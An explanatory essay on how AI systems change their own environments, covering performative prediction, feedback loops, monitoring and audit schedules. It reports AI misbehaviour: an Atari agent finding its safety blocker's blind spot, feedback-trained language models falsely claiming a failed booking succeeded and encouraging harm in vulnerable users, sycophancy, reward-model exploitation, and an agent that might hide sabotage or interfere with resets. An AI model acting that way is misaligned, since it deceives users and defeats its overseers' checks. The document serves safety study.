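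## When the agent's own actions change the world

A nurse who supervises a tool that makes her decisions may get out of practice at making them herself. This is an endogenous shift, meaning a change caused by the system itself. Such shifts can be harder to guard against than outside changes because the system's behaviour affects their size and direction. A system that scores better after a change can also learn to cause it.

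### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper therefore replaces a single fixed data distribution with one for each model θ. This distribution, D(θ), describes how customers behave once the bank uses that model.

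Suppose 1% of customers would default if the bank charged no extra interest. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank adds enough interest to push another 0.5% of customers into default. The actual default rate, in per cent, is then 1 + 0.5 × the prediction. The bank trains its first model on customers who paid no extra interest, so the model predicts 1%. After each round, the bank retrains the model to predict the default rate it just observed. The table shows the results for a factor of 0.5 and for a factor of 1.2.

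| Round | Prediction (factor 0.5) | Actual rate | Prediction (factor 1.2) | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.75% | 2.2% | 3.64% |
| 3 | 1.75% | 1.875% | 3.64% | 5.37% |
| 4 | 1.875% | 1.94% | 5.37% | 7.44% |

With a factor of 0.5, retraining moves the prediction toward 2%, where it matches the outcome. If the bank keeps its first model instead, the prediction stays half a percentage point too low. With a factor of 1.2, the error grows by a fifth with each retraining, and the sixteenth would produce a prediction above 100%. Keeping the first model would then be less harmful than retraining it.

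A model is **performatively stable** if it has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. In the first case, this is the model that predicts 2%. A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. The two can be very different. Suppose the bank measures error by the squared difference between the prediction and each customer's outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The stable prediction of 2% has an average error of 0.0196. The optimal prediction is 0%, even though it is slightly too low. The bank then charges no extra interest, so only 1% of customers default and the average error is 0.01.

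Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. γ is a lower limit on how strongly the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1 to guarantee convergence.

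Without this condition, retraining can alternate between predictions without settling. If a navigation app predicts that the main road will be clear, everyone takes it and causes a jam. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, so everyone avoids the road and it is clear. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which no stable point exists.

If the condition holds, supervision can eventually stop. After seven retrainings, the bank's prediction is within 0.01 percentage points of 2%. But the bank can learn each model's effects only by using it, so if it needs a year to see who defaults, this takes seven years. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off. A learner that releases new models too often may shift the data so much that it has trouble converging, while one that never releases a model can't reach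 a stable point.

The theorem still assumes a kind of stationarity, because deploying the same model must always produce the same distribution. Suppose a recession raises the default rate that would occur without extra interest from 1% to 1.1%. The stable point then moves from 2% to 2.2%, so the feedback doubles the effect of the outside change. If a bank had stopped retraining at 2%, its prediction would be wrong again.

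### People and programs that adapt

The same model can have different effects over time if others learn how to respond to it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define **endogenous non-stationarity** as a change in the transition dynamics or the measure of reward caused by other agents adapting to a deployed policy. These agents can be people, institutions or other algorithms. For example, job applicants may rewrite their CVs to suit a screening program, regulators may change the rules for automated trading, and pricing algorithms may learn from one another's prices.

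Suppose the hospital robot always stops for people. In its first week, most people step aside out of caution. Once they learn that it always stops, they walk in front of it, and the robot takes twice as long to drive down the corridor. The robot's policy hasn't changed, but the transition function has. Trivedi and colleagues call one-sided optimization "self-undermining", because the more an agent exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour.

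The 2024 guarantee by Plaut and colleagues would still hold if people responded to the robot's actions by putting it in new situations. Their 2025 result doesn't cover the slower corridor, and neither result covers a nurse who changes her policy in response to what the robot does.

Trivedi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical radiology department in which doctors lose skill and confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from those confirmations. The AI would then agree more often with the doctors, its mentors, even if both were getting worse. In their position paper, they argue from examples like this one and don't measure how quickly such adaptation happens.

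### A human overseer, then a trained blocker

An agent can also defeat a fixed safeguard just by learning its task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari video games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined differently for each game. They then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions and replace the person for the rest of the training. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

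| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.1 deaths per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 without oversight |

The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes. But the catastrophe in Pong was very easy to recognize, and the one in Road Runner was harder. Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets a player repeat the first level, where an unskilled agent can earn more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of dying like this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker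 didn't recognize the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

The game's rules stayed the same, but the blocker saw a different mix of situations because the agent had learned to go somewhere new. The agent could get past the blocker without understanding it, because it tried actions partly at random and repeated those that earned points, so it was effectively searching for the blocker's mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate them.

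The agent's learning also made supervision slower. The Pong blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. At first, one observation in 166 was an example, and a person needed 0.8 seconds for each observation, so collecting them took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of watching. Examples are therefore quickest to collect before the agent becomes competent, but those early examples don't cover what a competent agent will do later.

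The agent still needed the blocker even though it rarely attempted catastrophic actions. After it had mastered Pong, its probability of taking one particular catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 as it continued to learn, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker never stopped causing them.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human overseer back when the mix of situations starts to shift. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for training robots, instead lets an automated overseer keep learning alongside the robot, and a person can still take over.

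### Whose preferences count

An AI system that serves people can change the preferences they use to judge it. Methods that assume a fixed reward function leave this out, so *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as changing over time and responding to the AI's actions.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now and would give the first such action a reward of −100. Once he has changed, he would give each later one a reward of +100, so changing him earns a total of 800 over ten steps. If doing nothing earns 0, a system that maximizes Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment will change him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

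What the AI should do depends on whose preferences count:

| Whose preferences count | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories, given more than two steps |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
| Those of both possible Bobs, who must each prefer the result to no AI action | Does nothing |

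The last rule protects Bob, but it could also prevent useful influence. A tutor or therapist is supposed to change people, and for any given change, some possible version of the person may object. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or can be too restrictive to be useful. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

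Counting Bob's beliefs as part of the environment's state wouldn't settle whether the rewards should come from Bob as he was before the agent changed his beliefs or as he is afterward. Retraining might not help either, because Bob would now ask for more conspiracy theories.

Restricting how far ahead the AI plans only partly solves the problem. An AI that planned one or two steps ahead would have nothing to gain from changing Bob. But a short-sighted system may prefer clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later, while one that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

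### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected ratings of the latest model's answers and trained it to get better ratings.

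The model started out almost entirely harmless but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked it to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the original model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

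In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with the rest. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also detected no difference in this model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved models' scores on such tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much.

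The experiment used only simulated users designed to reward harm, so it doesn't show how common such users are. It does show that a good average can hide harm to a small group if the model can recognize its members.

ChatGPT soon had a milder problem of this kind. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

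The tests before release had looked good. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

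OpenAI kept monitoring the model after release and within days found the problem its tests had missed. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The episode shows that training on users' approval had changed the model, but not that users had changed as a result of using it.

Researchers disagree about how much training on feedback contributes to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found sycophancy in models that had not yet had such training, though the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models. Sycophancy also remains common. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measures moral sycophancy, or siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user takes.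 ChatGPT-5.3's rate was about 45% in the chat product but 20% through the programming interface that developers use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also had higher rates in the chat product, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was 43% in the chat product and 82% through the programming interface. For all four models, testing only the programming interface would have given a misleading estimate of sycophancy in the chat product.

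### Feedback loops in use

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over many months, each version's conversations with users helped train the next. The reward model learned which of two replies human annotators found more engaging.

The table below gives the accuracy of four reward models on successive batches of comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each model learned from all batches up to the date in its row.

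| Training data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September model had lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Training on new comparisons restored accuracy without harming performance on earlier batches. But the table doesn't show how much of the decline the chatbots caused, because the product and its users were changing too. A reward model may also do better on a batch simply because it learned from that batch.

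Relying too much on the reward model caused a failure in the twelfth version. The reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones in 70.7% of user conversations, an unusually high share, but in a test with real users, active users used the chatbots 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. The real-user tests each lasted a week and measured use, so they could detect a less engaging chatbot but not a gradual change in what users believed or wanted.

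A feedback loop can form even when no one retrains the model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies populations of language models whose accumulated recommendations influence later choices, while the models' weights and the available options stay the same. Freezing a model after testing therefore doesn't prevent this kind of shift.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that models can degenerate when repeatedly trained on generated text, but that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the process. But if the people who supply the real data have been talking to the model, their text may carry the model's influence back into training.

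### Why small steps are hard to detect

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags situations that differ greatly from familiar ones, but it can miss a large change that an agent causes gradually. Suppose staff leave a little more equipment in the corridors each day because the hospital robot steers round it so well. Each day's corridor differs from the previous day's by 0.005 on the detector's scale. If the detector compares each day only with the day before and flags differences above 0.01, it never flags the change. After 200 days, the corridor differs from its original state by 1, which is 100 times the threshold.

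The distance test of Plaut and colleagues does better because it compares each situation with stored answers instead of with the previous day. The robot would ask on the third day and then about every third day, roughly 67 times in all. But the nurse has been walking through the same corridors, and if she has got used to the clutter, she may approve each small increase, even though she would have rejected the final state had she seen it on the first day.

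The distance test also misses changes that the description of the situation leaves out. An assistant may see the same request from the same user every morning even though its earlier answers have changed what she considers a good reply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect drift that a model's own predictions cause, which is a different task from recognizing an unusual input.

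Comparing each new version of a system with the last one has a similar weakness. The share of positive replies from Meta's chatbots rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, an average of about one percentage point per update. Someone who reviewed one update at a time could consider each change too small to matter. A test that gives some users the new version and others the old one also can't measure the combined influence of all the versions if both groups used the earlier ones.

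A detector for unfamiliar situations would sometimes work. It might have caught the Road Runner agent, because the corner where the agent waited looked different from other parts of the screen. But if an agent keeps learning while a detector blocks unfamiliar tricks, the tricks that survive will be those that look familiar. Something similar happened in the booking experiment, where filtering out obvious lies left the model with a subtler way to avoid bad ratings.

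### When influence makes the world more predictable

An agent's influence can also make its own work easier. If hospital staff learn the robot's habits and keep its route clear, it meets fewer unfamiliar situations, asks fewer questions and makes fewer mistakes. This is a real improvement if keeping the route clear doesn't get in the way of patients or other work.

Predictable influence can still be harmful. At the bank's stable point, the model predicts that 2% of customers will default, and 2% do. A monitor that looked for drift or prediction errors wouldn't detect a problem. But only 1% would have defaulted without the extra interest, so the model's predictions cause half of the defaults.

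Trying to minimize the error can do even more harm. Suppose 30% of a riskier group would default without extra interest, and each percentage point of predicted risk again adds half a percentage point:

| Prediction | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

The optimal prediction pushes most of the group into default because that makes the outcome easier to predict. For the safer customers, charging no extra interest gave the lowest error by the same measure. Ordinary retraining would settle at 60% because it treats the data as unaffected by its predictions. A system that learned from the long-run results of its own predictions could learn that predicting 100% gives a lower error.

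An agent that asks a mentor for help can reduce its questions by learning what she wants or by influencing her until her answers become easier to predict. The query rate falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a population that grows more confident as its beliefs become less accurate. Each person observes an unknown quantity imperfectly and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their more confident beliefs.

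Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to their beliefs, and λ₂ the weight they give to its report, where 1 means full trust. Everyone's beliefs converge to the truth if n × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, and never do if it is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to prevent convergence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against the effect.

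Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of such a loop in about 840,000 ChatGPT conversations. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less diverse over time among users of GPT-4 but more diverse among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early evidence. A loss of diversity wouldn't by itself show that users' beliefs had become less accurate.

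## Guarantees that survive change and what they cost

A guarantee can survive change if it relies on a weaker assumption than a stationary world, or on permanent supervision. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases, but only while the system keeps receiving feedback on whether its predictions were right. Most methods of this kind respond to a change only after it has caused some errors. That may be acceptable if an error makes a delivery late, but not if it kills someone.

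### Learners that forget

The simplest response to change is to trust old evidence less. A learner can use only its most recent observations (a sliding window), give each observation less weight as it ages (discounting), or start from scratch at regular intervals (restarting). Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that all three can achieve the best possible growth rate of regret in a standard problem.

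In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, or "arms", and sees only the reward from that arm. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) lets the average reward of each arm change at any time, as long as the total change stays within a variation budget, V. The total counts only the largest change in any arm at each step. A single jump in average reward from 0 to 1 uses as much of the budget as a million changes of 0.000001. Regret here compares the gambler with someone who always picks the arm that is best at that moment, a stricter standard than always picking the best single arm.

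Suppose the learner restarts every m steps. Finding the best arm again costs about √m in lost reward, so T/m restarts cost about T/√m. Outdated evidence costs up to about m × V, because a change can mislead the learner until the next restart. The two costs are equal when m = (T/V)^(2/3), and the total regret is then of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this, apart from constants and factors for the number of arms. The following table ignores both:

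| Steps (T) | Total change (V) | Steps between restarts | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 million | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 100 | 0.1 |

In the first two rows, V is fixed and the average loss falls as the run gets longer. In the last two, V grows in proportion to T, as it does when the world keeps changing at the same pace. The average loss then stays at 0.1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the learner will approach the best choices. Besbes and colleagues point out that no learner can do so in this case. In their simulations with two arms, regret grew roughly like T^0.7 when V was fixed, and almost in proportion to T when V grew like T^0.9.

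Forgetting adds a lot of regret even if little changes. With fixed arms, a good learner's regret over a million steps is on the order of 1,000, compared with 10,000 when V is 1. The learner in this proof also has to know V in advance to choose its restart interval.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose weights stay fixed and that adapt only through the history they see when they act. Evidence from before a change can mislead such an agent, but it becomes useful again if the old conditions return, as when a nurse follows one rule in winter and another in summer. Run and Ding warn that average performance doesn't show whether an agent can adapt, and recommend measuring how well it recovers after a shift.

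Restarting is dangerous when errors are irreversible. The gambler has to try bad arms again to learn that they are still bad, and a robot that forgot the stairs were dangerous would have to learn that again. An agent with a mentor can ask again instead of experimenting, but then its query rate never falls to zero.

### A minimum rate of checking

A designer could also let the agent keep what it knows until there is evidence of a change. The mentor could collect this evidence by auditing some of the agent's decisions, with an **audit floor**, a minimum rate of checking that is always above zero. The audits should be random, because a robot that asked only in unfamiliar situations might never ask about the door of ward 7, which looks the same as before.

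Suppose the hospital robot is wrong in 0.1% of its decisions and a change raises this to 5%. Each audited error is 50 times as likely after the change, so it multiplies the evidence for a change by 50. Each audited correct decision is about 0.95 times as likely, so it reduces the evidence by about 5%. The hospital sounds an alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1.

After the change, each audit adds on average

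0.05 × ln 50 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999) = 0.148

to the logarithm of the evidence. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the alarm needs about 6.9/0.148 = 47 audited decisions. In practice, it usually sounds at the second or third error that the audits find. If the hospital never lets the evidence fall below 1 to 1, false alarms occur only about once in 50,000 audits.

If 1% of decisions are audited, the 47 audits before the alarm span about 4,700 decisions, of which about 230 are wrong. If 0.1% are audited, they span about 47,000 decisions, of which about 2,300 are wrong. If one error in 1,000 is fatal, the chance of reaching the alarm without a fatal error is 79% at the higher audit rate and 10% at the lower one.

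With a tapering audit, the same change therefore does more harm the later it comes. Suppose the total number of audits is ten times the square root of the number of decisions:

| Decision at which the change comes | Audit rate at that time | Decisions before the alarm | Errors before the alarm | Chance that none is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 940 | 47 | 95% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 9,400 | 470 | 63% |
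| 100 million | 0.05% | 94,000 | 4,700 | 1% |

A smaller change can cause more errors than a large one before anyone notices. If the error rate only doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, even an alarm designed to detect this change needs about 18,000 audits. If 1% of decisions are audited, that takes 1.8 million decisions, during which about 1,800 extra errors occur.

These figures also depend on the auditor recognizing every error. If auditors caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, an alarm designed for that detection rate would need about 350 audits after the jump to 5%, instead of 47. At an audit rate of 1%, the robot would make about 1,700 errors before the alarm went off.

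### Monitoring without a mentor

An audit requires someone who knows the right answer, but changes in the effects of actions can be detected without such a person. Formal verification relies on a model of the environment. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a program that runs alongside the system and keeps testing whether that model matches reality. The paper uses "alignment" to mean this match, not an AI system's goals.

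Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor then scores the prediction against what happens. One option is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting the state that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. Suppose the model gives the robot a 0.9 chance of getting through a corridor and a 0.1 chance of getting stuck. The score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it gets through and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it gets stuck. If the model is right, the average score is 0.18. If a new floor wax reduces the robot's chance of getting through to 0.6, the average rises to 0.66.

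The monitor reports an interval for the model's true average score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval is correct at every step of an unlimited run, whatever the environment does. Without assumptions about the environment, however, Henzinger and colleagues can assess a model's alignment only "thus far". If cleaners change the wax tonight, today's interval will still be correct for the steps it covers, but it won't describe how the model performs tomorrow.

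Because every past step counts equally, a long good record also delays the discovery of a change. By the paper's formula, with the wax in the example and a 95% interval, the monitor needs about 500 more steps to rule out a score of 0.18 if the change comes after 10,000 steps, and about 4,500 if it comes after a million. A monitor that happened to start at the moment of the change would need about 120, so regular restarts can help here as well.

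Henzinger and colleagues tested a version of the monitor that compares two models, using eight standard systems. When they inverted the probabilities in one model, the monitor took an average of 29 to 52 observations to identify the true model as better. With a milder distortion, it took 71 to 105 observations on five systems and reached no verdict within 1,000 on the other three.

The monitor takes less than a thousandth of a second, so it can run on every step. However, it has to observe the full state, and a model of how the robot moves wouldn't reveal a new rule for ward 7. Another version gives more weight to important events, such as leaving a set of states that the proof had treated as safe and inescapable. Even this version can react only after the system has left the safe states.

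### Training that continues after release

After a change is detected, the system still has to be corrected. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system for as long as it is in use. Its example is a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre.

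The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge decides, and each system earns a reward based on the result. The aim is a game in which honesty is the best strategy. The argument for safety has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play this game well.
2. An agent that plays it well is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
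3. During use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Continued training is meant to secure the third part. During use, debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. If the questions change, the agent is trained on the new ones. An agent that behaves well only during training also has less opportunity to misbehave, because training never ends.

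This approach suits cases where each error is small. If one decision can cost at most ρ, the k decisions between updates can cost at most ρ × k. For example, if the worst action costs €10 and the developers retrain after every 1,000 actions, the agent can lose at most €10,000 between updates. If a single action can cost a billion euros, even retraining after every action comes too late to prevent that loss.

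Over T steps, the total loss is of order

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T.

The first term grows sublinearly, but the second comes from errors that training never removes. With ε′ at 0.1%, the second term allows about 1,000 errors per million actions, which would cost about €10,000.

To support the fourth part, developers would have to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent is likely to get away with in one run. Suppose a run has 5,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, so it averages five errors. If sabotage needs 20 errors and errors occur independently, the chance of that many in one run is about one in three million. But an agent that wanted to sabotage the research could save its errors for one run without raising its average rate. The resets are supposed to prevent coordination between runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and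 that further training might teach it to do harm with fewer actions.

Supervision doesn't taper in this design, though a simulated judge does most of it. Continued training keeps the agent close to the judge's standards, so if the developers' standards change, they have to update the judge. Each update to the agent also produces a new model that earlier tests didn't cover.

Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques. For example, no one yet knows how to rule out that an agent deliberately avoids certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. They also explain that the third and fourth parts fail when a few errors can be disastrous. For such cases they suggest, among other ideas, applying the training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

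### Approvals that depend on what changes

Regulators have a similar problem when a product changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan as part of the device application, and the manufacturer can then make those modifications without applying again. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

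This resembles realizability, because the approval covers a change only if someone described it beforehand. The plan also covers changes to the device, not to its surroundings. When the pandemic altered the mix of patients, the sepsis model's alerts rose sharply, though nobody had modified the model in a way that could have required a new application.

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on what happens during use. *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, which leaves open how much checking is enough. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

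In 2026, the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type. Yet Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. If that is right, providers of these products must already monitor compliance with requirements that will not apply for almost two more years.

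Under the same amendment, providers with systems already on the market when the requirements take effect can keep selling the same type and model without further certification as long as its design stays the same. If they change the design significantly, they must comply in full, which includes a new assessment. Changes in the world don't trigger this requirement. A provider may therefore have a reason not to update an old model, even when its users or their needs have changed and an update would make it safer.

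Safety cases could have broader triggers for review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for research on when and how developers should update them after deployment. One approach is to attach a measurement to each assumption, because an assumption that no one measures can fail without triggering a review. If the case for the hospital robot assumes an error rate of 0.1%, an alarm from the audits should reopen it, as should a software update or a new use for a ward.

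Such reviews can limit how long a failing system stays in use, but they come too late to prevent the first irreversible error. California also banned Waymo from freeways only after repeated failures, though these served as warnings and were not disastrous.

### Checks before irreversible actions

Irreversible actions need a check before they happen. About 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, so checking every one in advance would take fewer checks than randomly auditing 1% of all actions. The audit would still be necessary to catch reversible errors and irreversible actions that the agent had misclassified.

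The classification can go out of date. Entering ward 7 was harmless until it became an isolation ward, when a single visit could spread an infection. Asking the mentor in advance also works only if the mentor knows about the change and answers in time. Waymo's remote agents could not always answer in time during the power cut.

### The case for tapering anyway

A high audit rate uses up time that supervisors could spend on more important decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the human capacity to check results will limit what an economy of AI agents can achieve. If so, designers will have to ration human checks. In the paper's model, a fixed amount of oversight keeps AI systems aligned only up to a point, and then alignment decays unless oversight becomes more effective. The paper also warns against letting AI systems check one another, because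 shared blind spots create false confidence.

Auditing more often can also make each audit less effective. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of errors early in a session and 5% later on. A supervisor whose detection rate fell that much would need 340 audits to find as many errors as 100 audits found before, so tripling the audit rate would gain nothing if it caused a similar loss of attention.

The robot may also need little checking when drift is slow. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the drift theorems imply that it could follow a mentor whose rule drifts at a rate of one in 10 billion with a query rate of about 0.003%.

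For sudden changes, a designer can weigh the cost of audits against the cost of a late alarm. Let c be the cost of an audit, h the cost of an error, q the audit rate and λ the chance that a change like the robot's jump to 5% comes on a given decision. Each change causes about 0.05 × 47/q = 2.3/q errors before the alarm, so the cost per decision is

c × q + 2.3 × λ × h / q.

This is lowest when q = √(2.3 × λ × h/c). If an error costs as much as ten audits and a change comes once in a million decisions, the best audit rate is about 0.5%. If changes are 100 times rarer, it is about 0.05%. If an error costs as much as 500,000 audits and a change comes once in a million decisions, the formula gives a rate above 100%, which means auditing every decision.

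The formula also suggests that auditing less after a long period without changes can be a reasonable use of the evidence. Suppose the designer doesn't know how often changes come and, after t decisions without one, estimates their rate as 1 in t. If an error is again as bad as ten audits, the best audit rate is about 4.8/√t, almost the same as the 5/√t of the tapering schedule in the earlier table.

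The weak point is the estimate of 1 in t, which doesn't assume a stationary world but does assume that changes come at a constant rate. A growing fleet of robots may change its surroundings more each year, and some changes are scheduled. If a hospital plans to open a new wing in March, it should raise the audit rate then, even if nothing has gone wrong for years.
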